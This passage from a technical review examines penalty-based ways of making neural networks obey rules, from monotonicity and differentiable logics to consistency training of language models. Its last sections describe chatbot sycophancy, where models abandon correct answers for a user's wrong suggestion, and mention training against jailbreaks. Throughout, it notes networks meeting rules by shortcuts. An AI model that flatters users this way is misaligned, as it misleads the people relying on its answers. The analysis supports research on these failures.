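The uniform penalty does steadily worse as the number of inputs grows, again as the volume argument predicts. Monteiro and colleagues also conclude that the shift significantly affects the training-point penalty in higher dimensions, but only the last row of the table supports this. With 400 inputs, the training-point penalty did as well as the mixtures. The table gives no confidence intervals, so a few bad runs could account for the 5.57%.

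The shift is also milder in one respect than the prediction errors suggest, because the inputs stay similarly correlated. All the weights lie between 0 and 1 before and after the shift, so every input tends to rise and fall with the total of the hidden numbers. The typical correlation between two inputs works out at about 0.75 in the training data and 0.8 in the shifted data. A change that broke this pattern, such as a recession in which salaries fall while debts rise, could produce inputs much further from the training points.

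### Comparing different records

All these methods ask how the output changes when one input changes and the others stay fixed. *DIM* drops that requirement and compares different training records. For each monotonic feature, it fits a straight line to the network's predictions in the current batch and then sorts the records by prediction. For each record and the next one in the list, it computes

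max(0, a · Δx − Δf),

where a is the slope of the fitted line, Δx is the change in the feature and Δf is the change in the prediction. It squares these amounts and adds them up. The idea is to give the penalty a reference trend, which *DIM* says earlier penalties lack.

This formula can penalise functions that obey the rule. Suppose the feature takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 and the network predicts 0, 1, 4 and 9. The predictions always rise, but the fitted line has a slope of 3 and the first step rises by only 1, so that step adds a penalty of (3 − 1)² = 4. With a single feature, an increasing function avoids the penalty only if its predictions lie on a straight line. This is because the fitted slope is a weighted average of the slopes of the individual steps, and those slopes cannot all be at least as steep as their average unless they are equal. *DIM* acknowledges that the linear reference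 could introduce bias where the true relationship is curved.

The formula can also give a penalty of zero when the predictions violate monotonicity completely. If the network predicts 0, −1, −2 and −3 for the same four values, the fitted slope is −1 and every prediction lies on the line, so the penalty is zero. *DIM* expects the fitted slope of a monotonic feature to be positive, but no term in the penalty requires it.

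Because the records differ in every feature, the penalty also depends on differences unrelated to the rule. In *DIM*'s main test, the network predicts the number of ride-hailing trips between pairs of districts in Chicago, which should not fall as the number of commuters rises. Two pairs of districts may have almost the same predicted number of trips although one has far more commuters, because the other has more jobs or better weather for walking. If the pair with more commuters comes second in the sorted list, the network is penalised for the difference, even if adding commuters to either pair would raise the prediction for that pair.

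The reported results are prediction errors, so they don't show whether the networks became more monotonic. On the Chicago data, mean squared error fell by up to 36%, but each figure comes from the best of five penalty weights, apparently chosen using the test data. The error also varies erratically with the penalty weight λ. For one network and one feature, it was 14.4 without the penalty, 12.3 at λ = 0.2 and 21.0 at λ = 0.4. *DIM* may well reduce overfitting by pulling predictions towards straight lines, but this is not the same as enforcing a monotonicity rule.

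### What a measured rate of zero supports

Several of the violation rates in Monteiro and colleagues' results are 0.00%. If a network breaks the rule at a fraction p of points, the chance of finding no violations among n independent points is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 10,000, this chance is 5% when p is about 0.03%. Someone who checks 10,000 points and finds no violations can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 0.03%. As a rule of thumb, this upper bound is 3/n, which is about 0.24% for the 1,235 people in the COMPAS test set.

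The bound applies to one network and to new points from the same distribution as the sample. Each of the 20 training runs produced a different network, so the checks on 1,235 people cannot be pooled into 24,700 checks of one network. Finding no violations on the training points gives no bound, because training penalised violations at those points. The bound can also mislead badly if it is applied to the wrong distribution. On Blog Feedback, testing only random points would have given a violation rate of 0.05% for a network that broke the rule on four in five posts.

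A violation rate of 0.03% may still matter. At that rate, a bank that scores a million applicants a year could have up to 300 whose predicted risk would rise if their salary increased slightly.

The measured violation rate also depends on how the tester alters each input. In *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, Tan (2026) trained two kinds of recurrent network, which read a sequence one step at a time, on artificial histories of financial exposure. Raising the exposure at any of the 24 steps should never lower the risk score. Tan penalised violations of this rule on pairs of inputs during training, then tested the networks on several kinds of pair. In one setting, the networks broke the rule on 6% to 7% of random upward changes, but on 34% to 36% of changes to a single step. When an optimiser chose the changes, the rate was 25% to 31%.

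Tan used a penalty weight of 1 and accepts that heavier weights would lower the rates, so these figures do not show that penalties must fail. In this setting, the true risk depends only on the highest exposure in the history, so raising any other step should usually leave the score unchanged. A network that has learned this well will have slopes close to zero at those steps, and many could be slightly negative. Tan counted every fall in the score larger than numerical error, so much of the 34% to 36% may be tiny violations. Still, a tester who tried only random changes would have reported about a fifth of the rate found for single-step changes, which are closer to how a customer's history might really differ.

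### Can a zero penalty rule out violations?

In *CAT Bond Pricing with Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, Seow (2026) gives an argument that seems to show that a penalty can guarantee monotonicity. It concerns catastrophe bonds, whose investors can lose their money if disasters cause enough damage. The price should fall as disasters become more frequent or interest rates rise, and it should rise with the level of losses that triggers the bond. Seow defines the penalty as the expected size of any slope in the wrong direction, over inputs drawn from a distribution that gives some probability to every region of the input space.

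If slopes vary continuously, a slope that is wrong at one point is also wrong in a small neighbourhood of that point. The distribution gives this neighbourhood some probability, so the expected penalty is greater than zero. An expected penalty of exactly zero therefore means that there are no violations anywhere.

The reasoning is correct, and it also applies to ReLU networks, whose slopes change abruptly. Such a network is made of linear pieces, so a wrong slope on any piece covers a region with nonzero volume. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* relies on the same implication for its uniform penalty.

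But nobody can observe a neural network's expected penalty. Training averages the penalty over a finite sample, and this average is zero whenever the sample misses the violations. A network with five continuous inputs might break the rule only in a region one tenth as wide as the input range in each direction. This region fills 0.1⁵, or one part in 100,000, of the input space. A sample of 10,000 uniform points misses it about 90% of the time and gives a penalty of exactly zero, even though the expected penalty is positive. The sample supports only the bound of 0.03% on the share of the space where the rule fails, and the region is thirty times smaller than that.

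*Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* argues that drawing fresh samples at every step solves this problem, because thousands of steps with 1,024 points each can cover the input space well. This is reasonable with a few inputs, but with 13, a region that spans a tenth of each input's range fills one part in ten trillion of the space, and a run of 10,000 steps would have about one chance in a million of sampling it. A trained network may have no region of violations that small, but sampling cannot rule one out.

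The same paper reports that the original penalty always left the smallest slope in the input region, as computed by a solver, slightly below zero. Finite samples may be one cause. Another is the square in the penalty, which makes the gradient shrink as the violation does. The remedy was to add a small constant b inside the penalty, presumably to require a slope of at least b as a safety margin. The printed formula, max(b, −slope)², would instead allow slopes down to −b, since it stays constant until the slope falls below that value.

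Seow's argument has not been tested this way, because the published networks were trained without the penalty. The conclusion lists adding it as future work. Seow instead plotted predicted prices against one input at a time. The curve from the most flexible of the three models wobbled slightly in the wrong direction, while the other two looked monotonic. For the plots against the interest rate, Seow held the trigger at $5 billion, which is outside the training data's range of $7 billion to $13 billion.

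## Training on the worst violations of a logical rule

Random sampling can miss a small region of violations throughout training. Instead, an optimiser can search at each training step for the altered copy of the input that breaks the rule most, and the penalty then applies to that copy. *DL2* (Fischer, Balunović and colleagues, 2019) combined this search with a method for turning rules that contain "and", "or" and "if" into penalties.

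### From logic to a penalty

Researchers call a set of formulas for this translation a differentiable logic. In DL2, short for Deep Learning with Differentiable Logic, every rule gets a penalty that is zero when the rule holds and positive when it fails:

- "x ≤ y" becomes max(x − y, 0).
- "A and B" becomes the penalty for A plus the penalty for B.
- "A or B" becomes the penalty for A times the penalty for B.

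The sum of two penalties is zero only when both are zero, while their product is zero when either is. DL2 has no formula for "not", which *Differentiable Logics for Neural Network Training and Verification* (2022) attributes to the penalties ranging from zero to infinity. Instead, DL2 rewrites the rule so that "not" applies only to comparisons, which it replaces with their opposites, so "not (x ≤ y)" becomes "y < x". It treats "if A then B" as "not A, or B".

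A table in the 2025 paper by Flinkow and colleagues swaps the two operators, giving a product for "and" and a sum for "or". The original paper and *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) both use a sum for "and" and a product for "or", as described above. The mistake is probably only in the table. One rule in the 2025 experiments requires an output to be at least 0.184 and at most 0.19. No output can violate both bounds, so the product of the two penalties would always be zero and the rule would not have affected training. But DL2 training raised obedience under adversarial search from 0% to 95%.

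Fuzzy logics use a truth value between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and the penalty is 1 minus the truth value of the whole rule. They usually have no formula for comparisons, so Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2024), in *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints*, used

truth of "x ≤ y" = 1 − max(x − y, 0) / (|x| + |y|).

This measures violations in relative terms. "21 ≤ 20" is exactly as false as "21,000 ≤ 20,000", whereas the DL2 penalty for the second is a thousand times larger. There are several fuzzy versions of "and" and "or":

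| Fuzzy logic | "A and B" | "A or B" |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(A, B) | max(A, B) |
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, A + B − 1) | min(1, A + B) |
| Product | A × B | A + B − A × B |

### A traffic-sign rule in numbers

One rule in the 2024 comparison concerns German traffic signs, which fall into six groups, such as danger signs and speed limits. The total probability that the network assigns to each group should be at most 0.02 or at least 0.98. The rule is meant to make mistakes less serious, so that a network that misreads a 100 km/h sign at least takes it for another speed limit.

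Suppose a network gives 0.30 to danger signs, 0.70 to speed limits and nothing to the other groups.

| Part of the rule | DL2 penalty | Gödel truth value |
|---|---|---|
| Danger signs at most 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.125 |
| Danger signs at least 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.469 |
| Either of these ("or") | 0.28 × 0.68 = 0.190 | 0.469 |
| Speed limits at most 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.056 |
| Speed limits at least 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.833 |
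| Either of these ("or") | 0.68 × 0.28 = 0.190 | 0.833 |
| Both groups ("and") | 0.381 | 0.469 |

The final penalty is 0.381 in DL2 and 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 in Gödel logic, but the more important difference is how training reduces it. The DL2 penalty falls when each group's probability moves towards its nearer limit, which means down for danger signs and up for speed limits. In Gödel logic, "and" keeps only the lowest truth value, which is the 0.469 that danger signs got from "at least 0.98". The penalty therefore falls when the probability of danger signs rises. Without labels to counteract this, training would move each group's probability towards 0.50 and so produce the indecision that the rule is meant to prevent.

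This happens because the formula compares the probability with each limit by ratio. A probability of 0.30 is fifteen times the lower limit of 0.02 but almost a third of the upper limit of 0.98, so the formula treats "at least 0.98" as closer to true than "at most 0.02". The Gödel penalty lowers the probability of danger signs only when that probability is already below 0.14.

The fuzzy logics still did well on real signs. Adversarial search found no violation for 63.61% of test images with the plain network, 88.61% with DL2 and 94.21% with Łukasiewicz logic, the best of the fuzzy logics. Accuracy stayed above 98% throughout. Most images probably start with group totals near 0 or 1, where the fuzzy comparison is steep. At a total just above 0.02, its slope is 25, compared with 0.96 for the DL2 penalty.

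"And" can also lose information. Fischer and colleagues consider two numbers that should both equal 1 but start at 0.2. Under a Łukasiewicz-style "and", the truth value is max(0, 0.2 + 0.2 − 1) = 0, and it stays at zero if either number rises slightly. The gradient is therefore zero, although both parts of the rule are far from true. DL2 adds the two shortfalls, so training pushes both numbers towards 1.

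### Obeying an "if" by making it irrelevant

Another rule in the 2024 comparison says that if the network gives "cat" a probability of at least 0.1, it should rate "dog" at least as likely as "frog". Suppose it gives 0.60 to cat, 0.05 to dog and 0.15 to frog. DL2 treats the rule as satisfied if either cat is below 0.1 or dog is at least as likely as frog. The first condition has a penalty of 0.50 and the second a penalty of 0.10, and DL2 multiplies them to get 0.05 for the whole rule. Training can remove this penalty by raising dog above frog, as intended, or by lowering cat below 0.1, even when the picture shows a cat.

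Some networks took the second route. The plain network was 62.83% accurate on photographs in ten classes. Training with similar rules for all ten classes cut accuracy to between 13% and 19% for five of the fuzzy logics, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. One of these networks obeyed the rules on 97.07% of images under adversarial search. Training with DL2 avoided this loss of accuracy. Its network was 65.54% accurate and obeyed the rules 61.69% of the time, compared with 36.96% for the plain network.

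Accuracy doesn't always reveal the shortcut. One rule about handwritten digits had two halves. The first applied when the network gave the even digits a total probability of at least 0.6, and the second when it gave the odd digits at least that much. With the product logic, accuracy was 91.10%, about the same as without the rule, and obedience under adversarial search was 99.94%. But one half applied to every test image and the other to none, although about half of the digits are even. To detect this, a tester has to count how often each "if" part is true.

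### Finding the worst copy

The search, called projected gradient ascent, changes the input while the weights stay fixed:

1. Start from a random copy in the allowed region, for example an image with each pixel changed by up to 0.3.
2. Compute how the penalty would change if each input number changed slightly.
3. Move the copy a small step in the direction that raises the penalty.
4. Return any number that has left its allowed range to the nearest allowed value. This is the "projection".
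5. Repeat, restart from other random copies, and keep the copy with the largest penalty.

Training then changes the weights to reduce

task loss + λ × (largest penalty over all allowed copies).

The earlier objective used the average penalty over random copies. The search can only approximate the largest penalty, and never overestimates it.

For images, the worst copy can be much worse than a typical one. Suppose an output depends on 784 pixels, and changing any pixel by 1 changes the output by 0.004, up for some pixels and down for others. If every pixel changes by a random amount of up to 0.3, most of the effects cancel. The output typically changes by about 0.02, and by less than 0.05 in about 99% of cases. If every pixel changes by 0.3 in its harmful direction, the effects add up to 0.94.

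Fischer and colleagues report that the search made each epoch roughly ten times as long, whereas checking rules only on training examples roughly doubled the time.

Their method needs no labels for the rule, and one experiment used no labels at all. They trained a network to find the distance from one point in a graph to every other point, using only logical facts, such as that each point is one step further away than one of its neighbours. The network's mean squared error was 0.103, compared with 0.0895 for a network trained on the right answers and 0.668 for always guessing 1. This experiment penalised violations on the training graphs and needed no search for worse ones.

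### Handwritten digits

In 2025, Flinkow and colleagues used the search to train digit classifiers on the invariance rule described earlier, with pixel changes of up to 0.3 and a tolerance of 0.05.

| Training | Obeyed on random copies | Obeyed on adversarial copies | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 85.64% | 0.49% | 99.30% |
| DL2 | 98.08% | 92.38% | 96.96% |
| Fuzzy logic | 99.15% | 92.18% | 86.27% |

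Training with the rule seems to help only moderately when the network is tested on random copies, but it greatly improves results on adversarial copies. It also makes the network substantially less accurate. On 10,000 test digits, the plain network makes 70 errors, compared with 304 for the one trained with DL2 and 1,373 for the one trained with fuzzy logic.

The rule has no "and", "or" or "if", so the two logics differ only in how they penalise one comparison. If the output changes by d, the DL2 penalty has a slope of 1 whenever d is above 0.05. The fuzzy penalty has a slope of 10 just above 0.05 but about 0.3 at d = 0.5, so it gives small violations more weight than large ones. This may have contributed to fuzzy logic's lower accuracy, but the ranking of the two logics varies between experiments. In the 2024 comparison, with pixel changes of up to 0.4 and a tolerance of 0.1, the network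 trained with fuzzy logic was almost as accurate as the one trained with DL2 (91.02% against 92.97%) and obeyed the rule more often under adversarial search (93.47% against 80.82%).

The 2025 figures are somewhat optimistic, because Flinkow and colleagues used the test set to choose the best of the last ten epochs. With so many test images, this probably inflates the figures only a little, unless the results varied a lot between epochs. They also report one result for each method, without showing how much it would vary if they retrained the network.

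### A drone controller

The same paper describes a controller trained for a small gliding drone modelled on the seed of the Javan cucumber. The network takes six inputs, including the drone's speed, pitch and position, and shifts the drone's centre of mass so that it follows a sloping line. Here the allowed region is a box with separate limits for each input. For example, one rule covers only pitch angles between −0.786 and −0.747 radians.

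| Rule | Training | Prediction error | Obeyed on random copies | Obeyed on adversarial copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far above the line: pitch down | Labels only | 0.00036 | 96.88% | 34.38% |
| | DL2 | 0.00066 | 100% | 98.44% |
| | Fuzzy logic | 0.00069 | 100% | 98.44% |
| Near the line at a suitable angle: intermediate output | Labels only | 0.00036 | 23.44% | 0% |
| | DL2 | 0.00104 | 100% | 95.31% |
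| | Fuzzy logic (four versions) | 0.00108–0.00112 | 100% | 82.81–85.94% |
| Just above the line, fast and pitching down: pitch up | Labels only | 0.00036 | 0% | 0% |
| | DL2 | 0.00123 | 100% | 95.31% |
| | Fuzzy logic | 0.00116 | 100% | 92.19% |
| Near the line: smooth output | Labels only | 0.00036 | 57.81% | 0% |
| | DL2 | 0.00185 | 100% | 71.88% |
| | Fuzzy logic | 0.00217 | 100% | 93.75% |

The smoothness rule requires the output to change by no more than 0.3 times the distance between the two inputs. Training with DL2 made the controller satisfy the rule on every randomly perturbed input but on only 71.88% of adversarial ones, and prediction error rose about fivefold. The output ranges from 0.181 to 0.193, so if the error is in the same units, it rose from 3% to 15% of that range. Training may have improved compliance partly by flattening the output, since a constant output always satisfies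 the rule.

The paper doesn't give the size of the test set, but every percentage in the table is a multiple of 1/64 (71.88%, for example, is 46 out of 64), which suggests that each figure is based on 64 cases or a small multiple of 64. With 64 cases, the 71.88% has a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 81%, and a perfect score on random copies shows only that the violation rate is probably below about 5%. Fuzzy logic's lead on the smoothness rule is too large to be sampling noise alone, but the difference between 95.31% and 92.19% would be only two cases out of 64. Choosing the best epoch on so few cases could also add several points to a score.

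The rule for fast flight may contain a mistake. The paper defines "moving fast" as a forward velocity of −0.3 metres per second or less, but forward velocities in the data run from 0.97 to 3.49, so the rule as printed never applies in that range. The limit would make sense for the drone's other velocity, which runs from −0.61 to −0.04.

### When the search finds nothing

In 2024, Flinkow and colleagues tested how reliably a failed adversarial search indicates that a network obeys a rule. They trained small digit classifiers on a rule that a solver could check: for any pixel changes of up to 0.4, the raw score for the correct digit should stay at or above 3. Adversarial search found no violation on any test image after training with either DL2 or fuzzy logic. They then gave a solver 30 seconds for each of 500 images. With DL2, the solver finished on 356 images, proving the rule for 73 and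 finding violations that the search had missed on the other 283. With fuzzy logic, it finished on 293 images and proved the rule for 27.

Training still helped, since the solver proved the rule for none of the 500 images with the plain network. For changes of up to 0.1, the solver proved the rule for more than 99% of the images it finished checking on networks trained with either logic, compared with 50% for the plain network. But at the size of change used in training, networks scored 100% in the search even though they broke the rule on more than half of the images.

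The penalty itself can cause the search to fail. Wherever the rule holds, the DL2 penalty and its gradient are exactly zero, so a search that starts there never moves. After training, nearly every random starting point obeys the rule, so the adversarial search is little better than random sampling.

The original DL2 search avoids this by minimising the penalty for the opposite of the rule. If the rule allows the output to change by up to 0.05 and a copy changes it by 0.01, the opposite rule has a penalty of 0.04, which falls as the change approaches 0.05. The search stops at the first violation it finds, which may not be the worst.

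The problem probably affects the 2025 digit results too. The DL2 network obeyed the rule on 98.08% of random copies. With 30 random starts per image, at least 56% of images should have had no start that broke the rule (0.9808³⁰ ≈ 0.56). If the search used gradient ascent on the DL2 penalty, as the paper's formula implies, it could not have moved on those images, so the true rate of obedience could be well below 92.38%.

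The results for the rules about cats, dogs and frogs are a clearer sign that the search for the worst case failed. The network trained with Gödel logic obeyed these rules on 65.08% of random copies and 86.08% of adversarial ones, so the search found fewer violations than random sampling did.

### Quantitative linear logic

Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, tried to fix the vanishing gradient. In their logic, QLL, the value of a rule can be any number, positive or negative. A value of zero or less means that the rule holds, and a more negative value means that it holds with more room to spare. The comparison "x ≤ y" becomes simply x − y. "And" and "or" are smooth versions of the maximum and minimum:

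"A and B" = (1/p) · log(e^(pA) + e^(pB))

"A or B" = −(1/p) · log(e^(−pA) + e^(−pB))

The number p sets how closely the smooth versions follow the true maximum and minimum. Suppose p = 5, A fails by 0.4 (A = 0.4) and B holds by 0.2 (B = −0.2). The value of "A and B" is then 0.41, and about 95% of its gradient goes to A, the part that fails. The other 5% goes to B, so the search can still move towards inputs that violate B.

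To test the effect on the search, Flinkow and colleagues attacked each trained network twice, once with a search based on the logic used in training and once with one based on QLL. They then ran a solver on a random subset of the test images, again with a 30-second limit per image. The figures are averages over five training runs, with p = 5.

| Rule | Training | Accuracy | Obeyed: own search | Obeyed: QLL search | Proved | Undecided |
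|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct digit keeps the highest score | Labels only | 97.6% | – | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | Gödel | 97.5% | 94.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| | DL2 | 97.1% | 70.4% | 23.1% | 10.4% | 26.4% |
| | QLL | 96.1% | 67.7% | 67.8% | 46.0% | 30.0% |
| Correct digit's score stays above a threshold | DL2 | 97.6% | 100% | 62.7% | 24.2% | 29.2% |
| | QLL | 97.5% | 100% | 100% | 93.4% | 6.6% |
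| Clothing scores above footwear, and vice versa | Labels only | 87.4% | – | 35.8% | 19.0% | 1.8% |
| | DL2 | 86.9% | 99.8% | 61.8% | 31.0% | 36.6% |
| | QLL | 85.2% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 87.2% | 12.0% |
| Exactly one of two opposite dice faces | Labels only | 83.8% | – | 25.6% | 6.2% | 5.6% |
| | DL2 | 83.7% | 90.0% | 34.1% | 3.2% | 6.5% |
| | QLL | 82.5% | 51.5% | 49.7% | 14.7% | 5.9% |

The Gödel network in the first group seemed to obey the rule on 94.7% of images when tested with its own search, which was little better at finding violations than random copies (95.3%). The QLL search found violations on nearly all the images, so the network was almost as fragile as the plain one. Anyone comparing training methods should therefore test all the networks with the same strong search, and preferably with several.

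The solver's results favour QLL even if every undecided DL2 case obeyed the rule. For clothing and footwear, DL2 would then reach 67.6%, while QLL has proofs for 87.2%. The gap is less certain for the highest-score rule, where the share of proofs had a standard deviation of 23 points across QLL runs. The dice test set has only 68 images, and most still lacked a proof after QLL training.

Flinkow and colleagues overstate their results when they say that QLL beats every competing logic on every rule. Signal temporal logic (STL), an older logic that also allows negative values, gave identical results on the threshold rule, as expected for a rule with no "and" or "or". On another dice rule, which forbids predicting two opposite faces together, the best STL and QLL settings reached 82.4% and 82.9%. QLL did much better than STL on the clothing rule (87.2% against 25.8%) and the highest-score rule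 (46.0% against 0%), so its version of "and" probably matters for those two rules.

QLL also changes the training objective, because its penalty keeps falling after the network obeys the rule. Training therefore continues to favour a larger margin. Ramirez and colleagues criticised penalties of this kind because they can reduce accuracy to satisfy a rule by more than it requires. Here the margin may be what makes a proof possible, and accuracy fell by no more than about two points on these rules. The experiments don't show how much of the improvement comes from the margin and how much from the better search. Training with the DL2 penalty on copies found by the QLL search would help to separate the two.

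The smooth formulas can indicate that a rule holds when it doesn't. If A and B both fail by 0.1, "A or B" at p = 5 has a value of about −0.04, and the proof that zero or less means obedience applies only in the limit as p goes to infinity. QLL also defines "if A then B" unusually, as B − A, which requires B to be at least as true as A. Training can still reduce this value by making A less true. In the rules that Flinkow and colleagues tested, the "if" part depended only on the label, which training cannot change, so the results don't show whether QLL would avoid this shortcut in the cat rule.

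All of these proofs concern rules about one run of the network, such as "the correct digit keeps the highest score". The 2025 invariance rule compares two runs, and in 2024 Flinkow and colleagues could not verify a rule of that form with their tools. They also did not test QLL on a monotonicity rule. For the slope form of that rule, QLL would change the penalty from max(0, −slope) to −slope, which would guide a search towards the flattest point even where the output rises everywhere. It would also reward the network for making the output steeper than the data support.

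## Rules on pairs of texts in language models

Words can't be changed in the small steps that adversarial search uses on images, so people make pairs of texts by swapping two sentences, rewording one of them or adding text. They need a reason to think that the rule still applies to the result. For swapped sentences the reason can be logical, but for added text it is usually a judgement that the addition is irrelevant, which can be wrong.

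### If A contradicts B, then B contradicts A

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second (makes it definitely true), contradicts it, or does neither, in which case the right label is "neutral". Two sentences contradict each other when they cannot both be true of the same scene, so their order should not matter. Write c(A, B) for the probability of contradiction that the model gives when A comes first. Minervini and Riedel (2018), in *Adversarially Regularising Neural NLI Models to Integrate Logical Background Knowledge*, penalised the drop in this probability when the sentences change places:

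max(0, c(A, B) − c(B, A)).

Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, started from the formula "A contradicts B if and only if B contradicts A" and translated it with product fuzzy logic. The truth value of "if X then Y" is min(1, y/x), where x and y are the probabilities of X and Y. Multiplying the values for the two directions and taking minus the logarithm gives

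|log c(A, B) − log c(B, A)|.

This logarithmic loss depends on the ratio of the two probabilities. If they are 0.8 and 0.4, the loss is 0.69 and the first penalty is 0.4. If they are 0.02 and 0.01, the loss is still 0.69, but the first penalty is only 0.01. In the second case, the model would not predict a contradiction in either order, so it breaks no rule. During the first pass through the training data, the logarithmic loss was positive for at least 97% of the swapped pairs.

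Li and colleagues also used transitivity rules, which involve three sentences. If John is on a train to Berlin, he is travelling to Berlin, and someone travelling to Berlin is not having lunch there. The first sentence must therefore contradict the third. With e for the probability of entailment, the loss for this rule is

max(0, log e(A, B) + log c(B, C) − log c(A, C)).

If the model gives 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the loss is log(0.81/0.3), or about 0.99.

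### Searching for sentences that break the rule

Minervini and Riedel first counted violations in three models trained on SNLI, a large collection of labelled sentence pairs. When the weakest model predicted a contradiction, swapping the two sentences changed its prediction 46.2% of the time. For the other two models, the rates were 16.7% and 9.8%. The weakest model also did not predict that a sentence entails itself for 23.8% of sentences.

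They then searched for violations during training by changing a word in an ordinary sentence, or adding or removing a phrase, and looking for edits that increased the penalty. A separate language model filtered out gibberish by rejecting sentences with high perplexity, meaning sentences to which it assigned very low probability. (The printed formula puts an upper limit on log-probability instead, which would keep the gibberish.) The symmetry rule holds for any two sentences, so nobody had to label the edited ones.

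Violations fell sharply, and accuracy barely changed. The best model's accuracy rose from 87.25% to 87.55% on SNLI and from 75.22% to 75.80% on MultiNLI, a more varied dataset.

For a harder test, Minervini and Riedel took the SNLI test pairs on which a given model broke the rules most badly, added each pair in reverse order, and labelled the reversed pairs by hand. Training with the penalty raised the accuracy of a model called DAM from 47.4% to 83.3% on its 100 worst pairs. Some of this gain comes from the selection, since the pairs were chosen because the original DAM failed on them, and almost any change to the model would probably have helped. Pairs chosen with a different model give a fairer comparison, and on 1,000 of those DAM improved from 60.9% to 70.1%. DAM therefore obeyed the rules better on new sentences too, but the rules were the same ones used in training.

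### Training on unlabelled pairs

Li and colleagues added their losses to the training of BERT, a leading language model at the time. They made unlabelled pairs by swapping the sentences in labelled examples. They also drew 100,000 groups of three photo captions at random from the same topic, and used them for the symmetry and transitivity rules. They drew another 100,000 groups for testing.

They reported two violation rates. The first is the share of all tested pairs or triples that break the rule. The second is the same share among only those where the "if" part of the rule is true, for example where the model predicts a contradiction in at least one order. Each row of the table adds a source of unlabelled text to the row above.

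| Training | Symmetry: all pairs | Symmetry: where "if" holds | Transitivity: all triples | Transitivity: where "if" holds | Accuracy: SNLI | Accuracy: MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 19.3% | 59.7% | 4.5% | 15.2% | 90.3% | 84.0% |
| + swapped examples | 6.2% | 28.1% | 3.0% | 11.6% | 90.3% | 84.1% |
| + swapped captions | 1.4% | 26.8% | 1.3% | 6.3% | 90.5% | 84.3% |
| + caption triples | 1.1% | 25.5% | 0.6% | 4.2% | 90.2% | 84.2% |

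Training on labels alone does little to teach a model the symmetry rule. A model trained on every label but without the rule losses broke the rule in 59.7% of the cases where it applied, compared with 34.0% for a model trained with the rule losses and only 1% of the labels.

The symmetry loss also reduced transitivity violations before any training on triples, but this may not mean that learning to obey symmetry helped the model obey transitivity.

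### Fewer violations by predicting fewer contradictions

For one run, Li and colleagues published the model's predictions on all 100,000 test pairs. Training with the rules cut symmetry violations from 16,091 to 1,302. It also cut the number of pairs with a predicted contradiction in at least one order from 26,803 to 5,327. Even if the model had still broken the rule in 60% of such pairs, as it did when trained without the rules, violations would have fallen to about 3,200.

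The transitivity rules show the same effect more clearly. Violations of the Berlin rule fell from 1.8% to 0.2% of all triples, but only from 49.6% to 46.5% of the triples that met its "if" condition. This rate also changed little for the rule "if A entails B and B entails C, then A entails C" (16.0% to 15.1%). The largest improvement, from 9.0% to 1.8%, was on a rule whose conclusion is that A does *not* contradict C, which a prediction of "neutral" satisfies.

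Li and colleagues point out that "neutral" may often be the right answer for randomly chosen captions. They also warn that without any labels, the rule losses can push every prediction to neutral. The labels evidently prevented this on the standard test sets, where accuracy held up. But nobody labelled the test captions, so it is unclear how many of the lost contradictions were real.

### Adding a user's opinion to a question

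Chatbots based on large language models often change a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one, a habit known as sycophancy. The corresponding invariance rule is that the answer should stay the same when someone adds an opinion, or other irrelevant text, to the question. Training a model to follow this rule is called consistency training. The version in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) has three steps:

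1. Give the model a plain question and store its answer.
2. Add a cue to the question, such as "I think the answer is B".
3. Train the model to give the stored answer to the question with the cue.

This method doesn't require knowing the right answer. Chua and colleagues applied it to GPT-3.5, using 10,000 question-and-answer pairs and an equal number of ordinary instructions to preserve the model's other abilities.

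### Stored answers and penalised gaps

Training on stored answers uses the ordinary task loss, −log p(stored answer | question with cue), with the model's own earlier answer as the label, so it does not compare two outputs.

Suppose a model answers a plain question with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, and that adding a cue for B changes this to 30% and 70%. If the stored answer is A, the loss is −log 0.3, or 1.20. The loss is lowest when the model always answers A, even though it gave that answer only 60% of the time without the cue. If training stores many answers to the same question, the loss is lowest at the correct split of 60% and 40%. The loss at that split is still 0.67, so its size does not show whether the model obeys the rule.

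Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, penalise the gap itself. At each step, the model being trained answers the question with the cue. A frozen copy of the original model reads the plain question and calculates how likely it would have been to give that answer. The penalty is

log p(answer | question with cue) − log p_frozen(answer | plain question).

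In the example, this is log(0.7/0.4) = 0.56 for B and log(0.3/0.6) = −0.69 for A, so training makes B less likely and A more likely. The average over the model's answers is 0.18, and it reaches zero only when the two sets of probabilities match. The feedback is also on the model's current answers rather than on stored ones, which never change.

A third method penalises differences in activations, the numbers a network computes between input and output. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) compare the model's activations on the altered prompt with those of the frozen original model on the plain question. The penalty is the average squared distance between the two across all layers, over the text that both prompts end with. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) applies similar penalties to other internal quantities,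 including the attention weights, which set how much each word influences the others.

All these methods keep the original model's answer to the plain question fixed. The contradiction penalties let training change both predictions being compared, so a model can obey the rule by making the same prediction for every pair. These methods would penalise that, because the original model gave different answers to different questions. However, training also preserves the original model's mistakes.

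### Effects on sycophancy and ability

Irpan and colleagues trained five Google models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. They tested the models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam whose questions were not in the training data. "Resisted" is the share of questions on which the model did not choose the wrong answer the user suggested.

| Model | Resisted: original | Resisted: stored answers | Resisted: activation gap | MMLU: original | MMLU: stored answers | MMLU: activation gap |
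|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 61.6% | 58.6% |
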